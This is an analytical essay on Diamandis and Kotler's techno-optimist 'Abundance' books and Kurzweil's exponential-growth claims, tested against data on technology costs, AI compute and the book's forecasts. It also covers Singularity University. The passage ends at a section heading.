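# Peter Diamandis and Steven Kotler's "Abundance" and the techno-optimism of Singularity University

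## What does "Abundance" claim, and does its argument about scarcity work?

*Abundance: The Future Is Better Than You Think* is a 2012 book by Peter Diamandis, an American entrepreneur, and Steven Kotler, a science journalist. They argue that technology will let humanity meet the basic needs of every person on Earth within a generation. Diamandis, the book's first-person narrator, founded the X Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that offers large cash prizes for technical breakthroughs. He and the inventor Ray Kurzweil also started Singularity University, a Californian training program for entrepreneurs and executives. By abundance, Diamandis and Kotler mean a world where everyone can get food, water, shelter, energy, education, health care and freedom, not one where everyone is rich. In *Abundance is our future* (2012), a TED talk he gave a week after the book was published, Diamandis described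 the goal as "a life of possibility" rather than a life of luxury.

Three sequels followed. *Bold* (2015) is a manual for entrepreneurs who want to build companies on the technologies the first book describes. *The Future Is Faster Than You Think* (2020) is about convergence, Diamandis and Kotler's name for several fast-improving technologies speeding one another up. In *We Are as Gods* (2026), they ask whether people and institutions can cope with an abundance they believe has already begun.

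Ezra Klein and Derek Thompson, two American journalists, published a different book called *Abundance* in March 2025. They argue that zoning rules and slow official procedures keep the United States from building enough housing, transport and clean energy.

The 2012 book became a bestseller, and most reviewers liked it. Kate Vander Wiede, in *The Christian Science Monitor* (2012), found no hype in it and thought Diamandis and Kotler had patiently answered every doubt a sceptic might raise. Ronald Bailey, science correspondent of the libertarian magazine *Reason*, judged the case "pretty persuasive" in "A More Better Future". Jon Gertner, in *The New York Times* (March 2012), called the book frequently interesting and sometimes uplifting, but spent much of his review on what it left out.

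### Aluminium and the orange tree

"Abundance" begins its argument with the history of aluminium. The metal makes up 8.3 percent of the Earth's crust by weight, behind only oxygen and silicon, but it binds so tightly to oxygen that it never occurs in nature in pure form. This made it precious for most of the nineteenth century. Chemists first isolated it between 1825 and 1845, and in 1854 Henri Sainte-Claire Deville's commercial process cut the price by 90 percent. It was still a luxury. Napoleon III honoured the king of Siam with aluminium cutlery at a banquet where lower-ranking guests used gold. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found a way to extract the metal from its ore with an electric current, and within a few decades it was cheap enough that people threw it away.

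(Diamandis and Kotler also tell an older story, which they credit to the Roman writer Pliny the Elder, about a goldsmith whom the emperor Tiberius beheaded for making an aluminium plate. In Pliny's *Natural History* the material is a flexible glass, and Pliny himself doubts the tale. The argument can do without it.)

After aluminum, "Abundance" turns to the example of an orange tree. Someone who has picked all the oranges from the lower branches will think oranges are scarce until somebody brings a ladder. On this view, scarcity depends on technique. Diamandis and Kotler conclude that few resources are truly scarce and that most are "mainly inaccessible". They apply this to energy, since the Earth receives far more sunlight than humanity could use, and to water, since 97.3 percent of the planet's supply is salty and a cheap way to remove the salt would make the oceans usable, as Hall and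 Héroult did with aluminum ore.

Diamandis and Kotler argue against the view that humanity must learn to live on less. They do not dispute its figures, and they repeat that people use 30 percent more of the planet's resources than it can replace and that it would take five planets for everyone to live like a North American. But while conservationists want each person to use less, Diamandis and Kotler want to increase the supply of resources.

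### The pyramid and the four forces

Diamandis and Kotler arrange human needs in an "abundance pyramid". The City Journal review, *too much is never enough*, traces it to the psychologist Abraham Maslow's hierarchy of needs. Food, water and shelter form the base. Energy, education and access to communications and information make up the middle, and health care and freedom the top. Progress on one level is supposed to help with the others. In Bailey's retelling of the water example, clean water saves children's lives, parents who expect their children to live have fewer of them, women with smaller families can take paid work, and the family has more to spend on each child's schooling. Diamandis and Kotler thought everyone could reach all three levels in about 25 years, by about 2035. In his TED talk, Diamandis spoke of three decades.

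Diamandis and Kotler expect four forces to bring this about. The first is exponential technology, meaning technology that keeps doubling in performance at regular intervals while its price falls. They take the idea from Kurzweil and apply it to computing, artificial intelligence, robotics, 3D printing and synthetic biology, among others. The second is the do-it-yourself innovator, who can now do with a small team what once took a government or a large corporation. Their examples are Burt Rutan, who built a private spacecraft, and Craig Venter, who tied with the US government in the race to sequence the human genome. The third is the technophilanthropist, who made a fortune in technology and spends it on global problems, as Bill Gates does on malaria. The fourth is the "rising billion", the world's poorest people, who gain customers, knowledge and a voice as they come online. Diamandis called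 this the biggest force, and expected three billion new internet users between 2010 and 2020.

Gertner compared the thesis to a four-legged stool, but the four forces are not independent. By Diamandis and Kotler's own account, cheap technology empowers the tinkerers, made the philanthropists rich and connects the poor, so if the first force weakens, the other three weaken too. Gertner himself objected that small teams are good at starting things but have to grow to finish them, and that most new firms die in what Californian investors call the Valley of Death, the stretch between a working invention and a product that enough people buy.

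### Why most people expect the worst

In his TED talk, Diamandis tried to explain why so few people believe the future will be good. He opened with a montage of grim news clips, then said that the senses take in more than the brain can process, and that the data goes first to the amygdala, a small structure in the temporal lobe that reacts to danger. People offered a dozen news stories therefore turn to the bad ones, he argued, and editors supply them. In the book he suggests counting the articles in the Washington Post, and puts the pessimistic share at over 90 percent. Yet over the past century, he told the TED audience, the average lifespan had more than doubled, real income per person had tripled and child mortality had fallen to a tenth of its earlier level. In *Technology Solved Scarcity—Now Comes the Hard Part* (2026), Kotler and Diamandis add newer evidence from Upworthy, a website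 that exists to spread positive stories. Researchers who studied more than 100,000 of its posts found that each negative word in a headline raised the rate of clicks by two to three percent.

Bad news probably does draw attention, and the long-run improvements in health and income are real. But a general bias towards gloom does not show whether a particular worry is mistaken. Gertner pointed to climate change, which only 38 percent of Americans then rated a "very serious" problem in a Pew poll, little sign that they were exaggerating the threat. At the same TED conference, the neuroscientist Tali Sharot presented the opposite finding, an "optimism bias" that leads people to expect things to work out, so both sides can cite psychology of this kind.

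### What the sunlight figure establishes

Hall and Héroult's process largely shifted the scarcity from aluminium to electricity. It uses so much power that aluminium is cheap only where electricity is. Desalination also uses a lot of energy, and Diamandis accepts the dependence: "if we have abundant energy, we also have abundant water." A good part of the scarcity argument therefore rests on the argument about energy.

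The top of the atmosphere receives 174,000 terawatts of solar power, and about half of that reaches the surface. Humanity used about 16 terawatts in 2008.

174 petawatts × ½ = 87 petawatts = 87,000 terawatts

87,000 terawatts ÷ 16 terawatts ≈ 5,400

525,600 minutes in a year ÷ 5,400 ≈ 97 minutes

The sun delivers a year's worth of human energy use to the Earth's surface in a little over an hour and a half. Diamandis has been loose with the number. He told the TED audience that it takes 88 minutes, and in a 2023 debate with the geopolitical strategist Peter Zeihan, according to Podchaser's transcript, he put the ratio of solar energy to human use at 8,000. His point would hold even if he were wrong by a factor of ten.

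The claim also holds after allowing for practical losses. Averaged over day, night and all latitudes, 87 petawatts comes to about 170 watts per square metre. If panels turn a fifth of that into electricity, generating 16 terawatts would take about 470,000 square kilometres of panels laid edge to edge, an enormous but physically possible area somewhat smaller than Spain.

Comparing the supply of sunlight with demand leaves out money. Sunlight is free, but panels, land, cables and overnight storage are not, and their cost can't be calculated from that comparison. Bauxite, the ore of aluminium, was just as plentiful in 1850 as in 1890, though the metal was much cheaper by 1890. Zeihan made a similar point about solar panels, saying that turning raw silicon into a finished panel takes seven times as much energy as making the same volume of aluminium. The price record is more relevant evidence.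 Gertner thought the book's pages on the falling cost of solar panels and storage made a nearly airtight case for clean energy. That case would be just as strong if the sun delivered only fifty times the energy people need.

### From accessible to affordable

"Abundance" compares technology to a ladder that brings oranges high in a tree within reach, but they are within reach of whoever owns the ladder. For the book's promise to come true, the poorest people must also be able to afford the resources that technology makes available, and falling technology prices do not guarantee that.

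Take a hypothetical good that costs $100, of which $20 pays for a component that is improving fast and $80 pays for everything else. The component's price falls by 99 percent, to 20 cents. The good now costs $80.20. A spectacular technical success has made it about 20 percent cheaper, and further progress on the same component can take off no more than another 20 cents. How far the price can fall depends on how much of the cost the improving part made up at the start:

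| Improving part, as a share of a $100 cost | Cost after that part falls by 99% | Total saving |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | $80.20 | 19.8% |
| 50% | $50.50 | 49.5% |
| 90% | $10.90 | 89.1% |

Aluminium belongs near the bottom of the table because nearly all the difficulty was in extracting the metal from its ore. Computing also belongs there, unlike much of what people need.

Water is one example. Among Diamandis and Kotler's favourite inventions is the Slingshot, a purifier about the size of a small refrigerator, designed by Dean Kamen. Diamandis reported that it could make 1,000 litres of drinking water a day from any source, including a latrine, for less than two cents a litre. At two cents a litre, a family of five that lives on $6 a day and uses 20 litres per person each day for drinking, cooking and washing would spend $2 a day on water, a third of its income. Gertner complained that the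 book first presents the machine as an imminent leap forward and only later reveals that it is still far too expensive for wide use.

Diamandis and Kotler have a good reply, which is that the shares in the table can change. Africa went straight to mobile phones instead of waiting for telephone lines to get cheaper, so the cost of stringing copper to each house disappeared. Phones then came to include a camera, a map and a music player, and buyers stopped paying for those separately. When the moderator of the 2023 debate asked Diamandis for whom the future would be abundant, he answered that where a person lives matters in the beginning but not at the end. The first mobile phones were bad and only the rich had them, he said, and now a $40 handset works very well. This is true of phones, and it will be true of other goods to the extent that a new technology can replace the expensive part as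 well as improve the cheap one.

Some goods stay scarce even as technology improves. No invention makes more land within a short walk of a particular city centre. Taller buildings and faster trains help, but as people grow richer they bid against each other for the same sites, and higher rents can absorb what cheaper construction saves. Human care is also hard to make cheaper when a patient or child wants a person's time, because an hour of care still takes an hour of someone's work, and that hour becomes more expensive as wages rise elsewhere. The technology writer Peter Leyden, in *The Missing Tech Case for How We Create an Era of Abundance*, notes that over 25 years American prices stayed flat or fell for goods from highly automated industries, but rose for services that depend on costly skilled labour, such as higher education. Leyden expects artificial intelligence to bring those prices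 down by doing the skilled work, and Diamandis expects the same of medicine and teaching. That could well happen for diagnosis or algebra lessons, but less easily for lifting someone out of bed or keeping them company. The book's pyramid includes both kinds of good, with shelter, which needs land, at its base and health care at its top.

### Problems that are not technical

In the angriest of the reviews, Timothy Ogden (Stanford Social Innovation Review, 2012) charged that Diamandis and Kotler mistake symptoms for problems and prescribe technical remedies for troubles whose causes are largely social or political. His example was water. Diamandis and Kotler acknowledge that a water project depends above all on community support, and that maintenance workers need a reason to turn up. They then go back to looking for a better machine, as if recognizing these needs were enough to meet them. Ogden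 wondered what technology would fix global injustice "now that we know all people are created equal".

In a comment under the review, a reader, Sam Rosen (2012), gave roughly the answer Diamandis and Kotler would give: mobile phones also began as toys for the rich, then helped people in India and elsewhere move up in the world. This is the best counterexample there is, but it depends on the fact that a person can buy a phone alone and the network operator maintains the masts because customers pay by the minute. A village well has no such operator, and where users must organise and pay for upkeep together, a better device doesn't solve that harder problem.

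Bailey, who liked the book, made a related criticism from the opposite political side. He found almost nothing in it about the rule of law, property rights, open markets and free speech, which he thought had made the celebrated inventions possible. Freedom is a particular problem for the scarcity argument because it is at the top of the pyramid but is not a resource that technology could make accessible. Cheap communication can help people expose corrupt officials, as a Kenyan website for reporting bribes was doing at the time, but someone in power still has to give way.

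The education theorist Chet Bowers objected to the pyramid itself. In *Review of Abundance* (2014), he called "human needs" a misleading abstraction because the world has nearly 6,000 languages and peoples differ over what counts as meeting a need. Diamandis and Kotler present the lab-on-a-chip, a pocket device that tests a patient's fluids and sends the results over the internet, as health care for billions. Bowers pointed out that it would also change who has the authority to explain an illness and what part the community plays in healing. He worried more about what he called the cultural commons of growing food, crafts, ceremonies, and local knowledge of plants and soil, which people pass on face to face and mostly without money. A household that gives these up and buys the equivalents will look richer in the statistics while it becomes more dependent on wages and, Bowers argued, does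 more damage to the land.

He is right that Diamandis and Kotler count what people gain and barely consider what they lose. But his own alternative is underdeveloped. He concedes that some of these traditions involve exploitation and discrimination, and the lower levels of the pyramid are not especially Western, since parents in every culture want to keep their children from dying of dirty water. His critique is stronger when applied to the higher levels, such as education and medicine, where Diamandis and Kotler assume that one device will suit everyone.

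### Limits to growth: the debate with Paul Gilding

Diamandis's most direct opponent, former Greenpeace International chief executive Paul Gilding, spoke in the same TED session. In his talk, *The Earth is full* (2012), Gilding argued that the economy had outgrown the planet and that growth would stop because the system would break. According to Agence France-Presse's report, *Tech giants get lecture on perils of gadget worship* (2012), he told the audience that 50 years of warnings had brought almost no change of course.

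Diamandis acknowledged problems including species extinction and resource shortages, but argued that people see such problems coming well in advance and then solve them. He pointed to better sensors, robotics, synthetic biology and the Slingshot. He answered fears of overpopulation by arguing that educated and healthy people have fewer children.

Gilding continued the argument in *Will the techno-optimists save the world?* (2012). He called himself a believer in technology and markets, but he thought their solutions would come too late. He argued that natural systems respond with a delay. Carbon dioxide keeps changing the climate for decades after a power station releases it, so a fix that arrives when the damage becomes obvious is too late to prevent it. He also rejected the smartphone as proof of how fast things can change, calling it a "toy technology" that makes life more convenient and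 threatens no powerful industry. Clean energy has to displace an oil business worth $3 trillion a year, which he expected to fight back. He thought only strong government action, including a price signal, could displace it quickly enough.

Diamandis had the stronger case on raw materials. Gilding took the high commodity prices of 2012 as a sign that the world had reached its limits, but the prices of oil and most metals fell steeply over the next four years. The orange tree analogy does not help with waste. The atmosphere has limited room for carbon dioxide, and better technology for reaching oil, the ladder in the analogy, uses up that room faster. In the 2023 debate, Diamandis described the move from whale oil to ravaged mountainsides to deep oil wells as a series of successes in making energy abundant, but oil is a main source of global warming. He and Kotler conceded this in 2026, writing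 that abundant energy "has unleashed an abundance of carbon".

Solar power could still prove Diamandis right, since it adds energy without adding much carbon. But that depends on how fast the change happens and what drives it. According to Gilding, Diamandis expected the market to drive most of it, whereas Gilding thought it would take many decades without governments. Chris Anderson, who runs TED, asked the 1,500 people in the hall for a show of hands, and they split about evenly.

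## What is the exponential claim taken from Ray Kurzweil, and does it hold?

Diamandis and Kotler take their exponential claim from Ray Kurzweil. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) argued that people underestimate the future because they expect change to continue at its recent pace, when the pace keeps rising. He expected the twenty-first century to bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate.

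### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil's law depends on feedback, in which each generation of tools helps to build the next. His example in Edge's *What's Your Law?* (2004) was the computer. Engineers designed the first computers on paper and assembled them by hand, but engineers now use computers to work out many details of the next design. Cheaper computing also attracts more money, which speeds up the process further.

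He put the argument into a small model. Let V be the computing power that a fixed sum buys, and W the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Kurzweil assumed that V is proportional to W, and that new knowledge arrives in proportion to V:

V = aW

dW/dt = bV = abW

W = W₀e^(abt)

Knowledge and computing power then both grow exponentially. If spending on computers grows exponentially too, the growth rate itself rises, which Kurzweil calls double exponential growth. He believed that 49 calculating machines from the twentieth century showed this pattern. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001.

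Kurzweil defended the first line of the model as cautious, since one innovation often multiplies the effect of another. His only argument for the second line was that knowledge is cumulative. But if each discovery makes the next one harder, so that new knowledge arrives in proportion to V/W, then dW/dt = ab, a constant, and progress is linear. The model can't show which assumption is right, so the claim depends on the historical data.

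Kurzweil calls the nearly vertical part of the curve the singularity, and he expects us to reach it by 2045. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) traces the word to the point where a mathematical function breaks down, usually because it goes to infinity. Kurzweil admits that his own curve has no such point. Its growth stays finite and only looks like a rupture to people who can't keep up with it.

### Doubling times and the six Ds

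In *We Are as Gods*, Diamandis and Kotler (2026) apply the law to far more than computers. Once a technology can be written in computer code, they argue, it "jumps onto the back of Moore's law" and improves exponentially. They are careless about the speed. They first describe Moore's law as a doubling every 18 months, which gives about a 100-fold gain over ten years, and a page later as a "yearly doubling", which gives about 1,000-fold. Kurzweil's essay gives Gordon Moore's own figure as 24 months, which gives 32-fold.

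| Improvement per year | Doubling time | Gain after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 year | 1,024-fold |
| 41% | 2 years | 32-fold |
| 25% | 3.1 years | 9.3-fold |
| 3% | 23 years | 1.3-fold |

Every row of the table shows exponential growth. A technology that improves by 3 percent a year meets the mathematical definition, but that rate is too slow to support a theory of abundance.

In *Bold*, Diamandis and Kotler divide the development of an exponential technology into six stages, the "six Ds", and the camera passes through all of them. Photography was *digitized* in 1975, when Steven Sasson, an engineer at Kodak, built a camera that stored a picture as numbers. Progress was *deceptive* at first, because doubling the resolution from 0.01 megapixels to 0.02 and then 0.04 still gave a useless picture. Ten doublings from the start gave 10 megapixels. By then digital photography was *disruptive*,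 and Kodak, which had made its money from film, filed for bankruptcy in 2012. Pictures were *demonetized* when people no longer paid for film and developing, and the camera was *dematerialized* when it became part of the phone. Photography was *democratized* because almost anyone with a phone could take a picture. Diamandis (2015) made the same point about computing in *How exponential technologies will disrupt the world*, saying that a child in Mumbai with a smartphone has more cloud computing power than the chairman of MIT had twenty years earlier.

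The camera is a favourable example. Paper and chemicals only carried the information in a photograph, so digitizing it removed nearly all the cost. A meal or a water pipe can't be digitized in this way, because people need the physical object. The deceptive stage also gives an investor little help, because a technology that is about to take off looks the same as one that never will.

### How fast technologies improve

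Exponential improvement is common across technologies. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, collected cost and production figures for 62 technologies over periods of 10 to 39 years. They found that beer production and offshore gas pipelines, like computing, got cheaper by a roughly constant percentage each year, though more slowly. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, found the same pattern in 53 technologies, at different rates.

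These samples are small and include only technologies for which somebody kept good records. For broader coverage, Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020), in *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, sorted 5.1 million American patents granted between 1976 and 2015 into 1,757 technologies. They then measured how central each technology's patents were in the network of patent citations. A central patent links many earlier inventions to many later ones. Among 30 technologies whose performance researchers had measured directly, those with more central patents had improved faster, and they used that relationship to estimate the rates of the others.

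The average technology improved by 19 percent a year. More than 82 percent of them improved by less than 25 percent a year, and only 201, about one in nine, beat the 36.5 percent that the team gives for computer chips. The twenty fastest all involved software. Several of the technologies that matter most to Diamandis and Kotler's pyramid of needs were much slower:

| Technology | Estimated improvement per year | Gain after ten years |
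|---|---|---|
| Semiconductor devices | 42.6% | 35-fold |
| Batteries and fuel cells | 13.3% | 3.5-fold |
| Filtration, including reverse osmosis | 10.3% | 2.7-fold |
| Pharmaceuticals | 7.1% | 2-fold |
| Sewage and stormwater drainage | 3.4% | 1.4-fold |

These figures are estimates, and the very high ones for software are the least certain because hardly anyone has measured software performance over long periods. But the figures for software and sewers are too far apart for this uncertainty to matter much.

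The car engine is a good test of whether a technology speeds up once it becomes digital. Singh and colleagues estimate that engine-control software improves by 176 percent a year, and the engines themselves by 14 percent. The software improved rapidly, as Diamandis and Kotler would predict, but it did not bring the engines up to the same rate.

### Time or production?

Nagy and colleagues tested two explanations for falling costs. The first, their generalization of Moore's law, is that costs fall simply as time passes. The second, which Theodore Wright proposed in 1936 after studying aircraft, is that people learn from making more of a thing, so each doubling of the total number ever made cuts the cost by a fixed percentage. Nagy and colleagues made forecasts using only the data available at earlier dates, then compared them with what followed. Wright's law did best, with Moore's law close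 behind. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) also found only a slight advantage for Wright's law.

The two are hard to separate because production usually grows exponentially as well, and then they give the same curve:

cost = A × (total production)^(−w)

total production = B × e^(gt)

cost = A × B^(−w) × e^(−wgt)

Under Moore's law, costs keep falling even when production stalls, but under Wright's law they do not. Wars help researchers distinguish between the two because governments order the weapons they need regardless of cost. Singh and colleagues cite research on military goods in the Second World War which found that the passage of time and accumulated production contributed about equally to the fall in cost.

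If that holds more widely, about half of the progress depends on people buying the technology. *From Sputnik to Starship*, a study of rocket launches published in July 2026, projects that the cost of putting a kilogram into orbit will fall from about $3,800 to $300 by 2040. That forecast assumes the mass launched keeps growing by 13.3 percent a year, so somebody has to pay for launches while they are still expensive. Satellite companies probably will. A device that only poor villages need has fewer early customers, so Diamandis and Kotler's promise is harder to keep for such devices.

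### Do the curves level off?

The usual objection to exponential forecasts is that growth runs into limits. Kurzweil gives the example of rabbits in Australia, which multiply until they run short of food and space. Technologies often follow a similar S-curve, starting slowly, speeding up and then levelling off.

Kurzweil accepts that any particular method levels off, but replies that a new one then takes over. Moore's law was the fifth way of improving computers, after electromechanical machines, relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors. *The real cost of sequencing* also describes the long trends in computing as many S-curves added together. Singh and colleagues agree with him on this point too, having found that the flattening in older studies was often limited to one company or component, and that the exponential trend continued over longer periods.

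But the same research counts against double exponential growth, because the rate within each technology stayed roughly constant. It did not speed up.

Kurzweil's reply also explains past progress better than it guarantees future progress. He expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits, perhaps made from carbon nanotubes, to take over. Much of the growth has instead come from a different successor, graphics chips, which do thousands of calculations at once on largely flat silicon. In aviation, jets replaced propellers much as his account predicts, and Concorde was supposed to replace ordinary jets. But too few people would pay for Concorde, which stopped flying in 2003, and airliners cruise no faster today than they did in the 1960s. Computing has avoided this so far because its market has grown enormously, enough to support chip factories whose cost doubles about every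 four years.

### The tenfold claim

Diamandis and Kotler make a much bolder claim about computing in *We Are as Gods*. They write that the growth of computing power "exploded into tenfold annual growth between 2012 and 2022" and is now "surging toward one-hundred-fold gains". They don't say what they are measuring. The tenfold figure may come from OpenAI's 2018 analysis *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, which found that the computation used to train the largest AI models had grown about tenfold each year since 2012.

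Later estimates are lower. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI and computing, estimates that training computation has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010. Its data on individual models allow a direct check. AlexNet, an image-recognition network from September 2012, took 4.7 × 10¹⁷ operations to train, and Google's language model PaLM, from April 2022, took 2.5 × 10²⁴.

2.5 × 10²⁴ ÷ 4.7 × 10¹⁷ ≈ 5.3 million

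5.3 million^(1/9.5) ≈ 5.1-fold a year

10^9.5 ≈ 3.2 billion

Tenfold growth each year would have produced a gain about 600 times larger than the actual one. Much of the disagreement concerns AlphaGo Zero, the Go-playing program named in OpenAI's title. OpenAI calculated that it used 300,000 times as much computation as AlexNet, while Epoch AI's figures now imply about 1,400 times as much.

Training computation is also a poor measure of abundance. OpenAI attributed the growth in training computation mainly to researchers using more chips at once and being willing to pay for them. A company that buys ten times as many chips gets ten times the computation, but computing has not become cheaper for anyone.

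Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, reports the different measures separately. Training computation for the leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. The total capacity of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Performance per dollar, the measure Kurzweil used and the subject of Diamandis and Kotler's definition, has risen by 49 percent a year since 2023. Spending explains most of the difference, since training costs rise 3.5-fold a year, and 3.5 × 1.49 is about 5.2. Longer training runs have also helped, but Epoch AI expects them to reach their useful limit of about nine months around 2027.

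At these rates, none of the three measures comes close to growing a hundredfold a year. A hundredfold gain takes just under three years for training computation, five years for the capacity of chips sold, and eleven and a half years for performance per dollar.

The 49 percent figure also counts against Kurzweil's claim. The formula he fitted to his 49 machines has computing per dollar growing about 2.2-fold a year by 2025. In *Expect exponential progress*, published in The Christian Science Monitor in 2008, he predicted a billionfold gain per dollar over the next 25 years, which requires 2.3-fold growth a year. At 49 percent a year, the gain over 25 years would be about 21,000-fold. Epoch AI's 49 percent figure could understate the longer trend, because it covers only AI chips over three years, and prices barely improved until mid-2024 before improving quickly. But it is slower than the yearly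 doubling Kurzweil reported in 2001, and his theory required growth to speed up after that.

AI progress has sped up. On Epoch AI's index of model capabilities, the best systems have gained 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. Better software and more spending can produce rapid progress even when chips improve at an ordinary pace.

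### Convergence

Convergence is the theme of *The Future Is Faster Than You Think*, and Diamandis and Kotler's latest example of it is the PRIMA implant. This chip, two millimetres wide, replaces dead light-sensing cells in the retina and receives images from a camera on a pair of glasses. It needed advances in computing, AI, materials and the manufacture of tiny electronics. By their account, the average eyesight of 32 people in a British and European trial improved from 20/450 to 20/160, a little better than the American threshold for legal blindness.

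Advances in one technology do help others. Singh and colleagues suggest that this may be why technologies with well-connected patents improve faster. But Diamandis and Kotler go further, claiming that when exponential technologies meet, progress "stops compounding—it detonates". Suppose two technologies each double in performance every two years, and their effects multiply. The combination doubles every year, which is faster but still compound growth at a constant rate. If a product also needs surgeons, clinical trials and official approval, the slowest of these can determine when patients get it.

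Reviewing the 2020 book for Undark, the journalist Katie Hafner found it so breathless that it was hard to believe. She quoted a scene set in 2028 in which a commuter travels from Cleveland to Wall Street in 59 minutes by self-driving Uber, Hyperloop and flying taxi. Uber sold its self-driving and flying-taxi divisions before the end of 2020.

Hafner's more serious complaint was that Diamandis and Kotler leave out facts that complicate their story. They credited one drug with raising the number of Americans living with a rare lung disease from 2,000 to 40,000, but two specialists told her that better awareness and earlier diagnosis had also contributed. They praised the full-body scans sold by a company Diamandis had co-founded, and reported that 14.4 percent of customers had a problem needing immediate attention. They did not mention false alarms, unnecessary treatment, or the lack of evidence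 that such screening improves health. Even when convergence makes a test possible, it takes years of trials to show that the test helps patients.

### Singularity University

Singularity University began in 2008 at NASA's Ames Research Center, with Google among the early backers. It was not accredited and gave no degrees. In its best-known program, which ran for about ten weeks in the summer, students learned about fast-improving technologies and then formed teams to plan a venture that could help a billion people within a decade. A faculty member who reviewed *Bold* for the NZ Herald called the university an "abundance think-tank". The reviewer had feared overpopulation, shortages and pandemics before joining, but came to believe that the future in *Abundance* was arriving early.

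In 2012 Singularity University began converting from a non-profit into a benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a social purpose in its charter. That December it bought the Singularity Summit, an annual conference, from the Singularity Institute, a research group that Eliezer Yudkowsky had co-founded in 2000. The institute gave up its name as part of the deal and became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in early 2013. The two groups had some speakers in common and both used the word "singularity", but they expected different things from it. Yudkowsky's group thought that machines far more intelligent than people would be disastrous unless researchers first solved alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the aims people intend.

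Bloomberg Businessweek reported in February 2018 on allegations against Singularity University that included sexual misconduct by a teacher, theft by an executive, and sex and disability discrimination. By then the business had moved towards serving companies and their managers. It is now usually called Singularity and sells short executive courses, corporate training and events.

Some Singularity University students built companies. Made In Space put the first 3D printer on the International Space Station in 2014, and Matternet developed drones that carry medical samples between hospitals. Getaround, a car-sharing service that grew out of the first summer program in 2009, listed on the New York Stock Exchange in 2022 and closed its American business in 2025. None of the three has come close to helping a billion people. How much the teaching contributed is also unclear, since the program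 picked ambitious applicants who might have started companies anyway.

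## How have the book's forecasts and the XPRIZE competitions turned out?

Most of the specific forecasts from 2012 have reached their target dates. Diamandis made the ones about solar power, internet use and the Slingshot water purifier in his TED talk. The opening chapter of "Abundance" describes Masdar, a planned city in Abu Dhabi. In the chapter on education, Diamandis and Kotler discuss One Laptop per Child, a project to give cheap laptops to children in poor countries.

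| Expectation in 2012 | Result |
|---|---|
| Solar electricity at 6 cents a kilowatt-hour in sunny parts of the US by 2020 | Beaten by 2015 with a tax credit, and later without it |
| Five billion internet users by 2020 | About 4.7 billion in 2020, six billion in 2025 |
| Coca-Cola to test hundreds of Slingshots, then deploy them in 206 countries | No worldwide deployment |
| Masdar to house 50,000 people without carbon or waste | About 5,000 residents in 2023; zero-carbon goal abandoned by 2016 |
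| One Laptop per Child to sell hundreds of millions of laptops | Just under 3 million sold; no gain in learning in Peru |

### Solar power and the internet

Solar power got cheap faster than Diamandis expected. PV Tech's *Utility-scale solar in the US now averages 5 cents per kilowatt-hour* (2015) reported that the national average, not just the price in sunny states, was already below his figure. A federal tax credit worth 30 percent of the investment helped developers offer that price, but the forecast later held without it. *U.S. Utility-Scale Solar* (Seel, Mulvaney Kemp and colleagues, 2025) put the unsubsidized average at 6 cents for plants that opened in 2024, up 25 percent from 2022, implying about 4.8 cents that year.

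The recent rise in solar costs fits the theory less well. pv magazine's *U.S. solar LCOE on the rise, Lazard says* (2026) gives an unsubsidized range of 4 to 9.8 cents per kilowatt-hour, up from 3.8 to 7.8 cents a year earlier, and attributes the increase to capital costs, interest rates, tariffs and supply chains. Better panels have little effect on interest rates or tariffs. PV Tech's *Solar PV LCOE ticks marginally upwards in 2025, reaching US$44/MWh* reports that the worldwide average also rose slightly in 2025, to 4.4 cents.

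Solar electricity also loses value as it becomes plentiful, because all the panels in a region produce at the same hours. Seel and colleagues found that its average wholesale value fell by 35 percent in 2024, to 3.2 cents, less than power from new plants cost even after tax credits. Cheap gas and fewer heat waves explain part of the fall. But in California, where solar has a 30 percent share, its value was only 1.8 cents. Batteries let a plant sell power after dark, but raised the average unsubsidized cost to 8.7 cents.

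The internet forecast was nearly right. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, estimated that about two billion people were online in 2010 and about 4.7 billion in 2020. The total passed the forecast five billion a year or two late. About 2.2 billion people were still offline in 2025, nearly all of them in low- and middle-income countries.

### The Slingshot and Masdar

Diamandis told the TED audience that Coca-Cola would deploy the Slingshot, Dean Kamen's water purifier, globally if a large test went well, and that he had "every confidence" it would. Coca-Cola (2012) announced a long-term partnership with Kamen's company that September. Two months later, Westerling's *Taking On Water* (2012) described a plan to place thousands of machines within a few years. Coca-Cola put the purifier inside the Ekocenter, a kiosk that Popular Science's *Pure Genius* describes as a small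 shop with solar panels, wireless internet and two taps of free drinking water.

In 2013 Coca-Cola aimed for 1,500 to 2,000 units in 20 countries by the end of 2015. It opened far fewer kiosks, in a handful of countries, and the Slingshot never became a common way to purify water. The kiosk shows that Coca-Cola did not expect the machine to be enough on its own, since a village needed a shopkeeper and some income to keep the water running.

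Diamandis and Kotler used Masdar mainly to illustrate how much sunlight and seawater a desert city has, but they also wrote that it would "soon house 50,000 residents" and release no carbon. By 2016, the original completion date, its managers had given up the zero-carbon goal. Goldenberg reported in *Masdar's zero-carbon dream could become world's first green ghost town* that builders had completed less than 5 percent of the plan and that 300 people lived there, all graduate students with free housing.

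The city has grown since. In 2023, AP's *On sidelines of COP28, Emirati green city falls short* reported that 15,000 people lived or worked there, a third of them residents. Rasheed's *From vision to reality* quotes the city's executive director, who also puts the total at "more than 15,000" and cites three net-zero buildings and energy use 40 percent below the Abu Dhabi average.

Money was the main obstacle. Elgendy (2024) explains in *Masdar City* that the financial crisis cut demand for housing, and that the parent company then wanted the same return from Masdar as from its other investments. Fast technological change also disrupted the plans. The designers had planned a network of driverless pods with 100 stations but stopped after two because ordinary electric cars had improved so quickly. Planners have to commit to a city's expensive parts decades ahead, and rapid progress can make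 those parts obsolete before they are finished.

### One Laptop per Child

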